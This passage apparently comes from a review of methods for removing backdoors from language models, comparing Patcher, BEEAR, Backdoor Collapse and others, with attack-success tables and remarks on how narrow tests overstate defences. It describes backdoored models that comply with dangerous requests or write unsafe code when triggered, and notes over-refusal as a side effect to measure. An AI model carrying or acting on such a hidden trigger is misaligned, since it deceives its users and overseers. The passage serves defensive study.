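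Patcher quite possibly does not do this. The model can already distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, and to fit the training data it only has to stop making an exception for the trigger. To settle the matter, a tester could run a set of harmless prompts with and without the trigger and compare the number of refusals and the quality of the answers. Some of the prompts should only sound dangerous, because an overcautious model is most likely to refuse those. XSTest is a public collection of prompts made to reveal exaggerated refusals, but Gao and colleagues used it as an alternative source of clean prompts for the patch.

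Adding the missing case to the training would be just as simple. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, do this for text classifiers. They were responding to the same shift to another wrong class that occurs with images, which they call "trigger shifting". For each ordinary text, their method makes a copy with the trigger and computes the model's output probabilities for both, p without the trigger and q with it. The loss includes

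KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p),

which is zero only when p and q are the same. It also penalises differences between the model's internal representations of the two texts, errors on clean texts, and large changes to the parameters. If KL(p‖q) is at most ε, the trigger can change the probability of any label by at most √(ε/2), which is 10 percentage points for ε = 0.02. Chapagain and colleagues report higher triggered accuracy than with existing methods. They caution that training keeps the difference small for the triggers it uses and guarantees nothing for others.

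For a chatbot, p could be the original model's next-token probabilities for a harmless prompt without the trigger, and q could be the patched model's probabilities for the same prompt with the trigger added. Patcher already computes p for L_KL-safe.

### Repair without a reported prompt

Several methods are designed to remove a backdoor that nobody has reported. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the defender has seen none of the triggers used in the tests.

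Zeng and colleagues noticed that very different triggers shifted a model's internal representation of a prompt in a fairly uniform way. Their method, BEEAR, alternates between two steps. It first looks for a single shift δ, added inside the ninth of the model's 32 layers, that makes the model comply with dangerous requests. It then trains the model to refuse those requests despite the shift, while preserving its performance on 300 ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts never carry the shift, so BEEAR has the same gap as Patcher.

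BEEAR cut attack success rates in eight backdoored models from 47–95% to 0–7.5%. The model that started at 47% was built like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. By the formula for runs without a failure, 17 tasks without unsafe code are compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%. The test also favoured the defender, whose examples of unwanted code came from the same collection as the attacker's. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well when the defender is looking for a different kind of harm from the one the attacker chose.

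In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted known backdoors in a model and then removed them, an approach Bouger and colleagues also propose. They trained the model to give a fixed, harmless reply to two triggers of their own, and added a loss term that pulls the model's internal representations of the two together. The attacker's unknown trigger tended to end up in the same region and produce the same reply. They then trained the model to answer correctly when an input contained one of their own triggers. Unlike Patcher, this method teaches the model to answer harmless inputs normally even when they contain a trigger.

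They tested it on sentiment classification against three attackers' triggers: a word, a phrase and a longer text. These are the average attack success rates:

| Model | Before (%) | Fine-tuning on clean data (%) | Method of Lin and colleagues (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 95.60 | 41.47 | 5.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.98 | 90.29 | 2.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.33 | 89.58 | 4.42 |

Average clean accuracy rose slightly for all three models. The results for clean fine-tuning show why the variety of triggers matters. On Mistral-7B, clean fine-tuning cut attack success to 1.60% for the single-word trigger but left it at 100% for the longest trigger, so testing only the single word would have made it look like an excellent defence.

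Bouger and colleagues also found transfer between backdoors from different stages of training. The developers of the Gaperon model family had put in French and German backdoors during the original training, long before the researchers added the rest. Removing either the French or the German backdoor from the 8-billion-parameter model also removed the other and weakened one of the later backdoors, which switches the text to lower case.

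Their removal data matches the goal of generalisability closely, because the text after the trigger continues as in the original document. Their test is looser. For the French backdoor, they generate 25 tokens after the trigger and check only whether the language is French, so English nonsense would count as a successful removal.

When a method locates the trigger, clean prompts can be enough to repair the model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) deals with models that fill in missing words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It uses the located trigger and 512 clean prompts to train the model on its own output. Mean attack success fell from 95% to 1%, while mean usefulness, as scored by another model, went from 3.57 to 3.56. Individual results varied more, with usefulness falling from 2.84 to 2.76 in one case and rising from 3.88 to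 4.14 in another.

General ability is harder to measure for a chatbot than for a classifier, and each group has chosen its own tests:

| Work | Triggers in the tests | Measure of general ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | the reported trigger, on new prompts and in new positions | four tasks, plus code, medicine and mathematics |
| Zeng and colleagues | eight backdoored models, trigger unknown to the defender | MT-Bench (quality of conversation) |
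| Lin and colleagues | word, phrase and long text, unknown to the defender | task accuracy and MMLU (exam questions) |
| Bouger and colleagues | seven triggers other than the one removed | HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and MMLU (common sense, science and exam questions) |

Zeng and colleagues admit that MT-Bench mainly assesses style and may miss a loss of reasoning ability. Scores on it rose after the repair in all eight of their models, but the attacks had already done damage. One backdoored model scored 3.62 before the repair and 4.23 after it, while the model the attacker started from could reach 6.37. Comparing the repaired model only with the backdoored one shows a gain of 0.61 but hides the fact that it still scores more than two points below the original.
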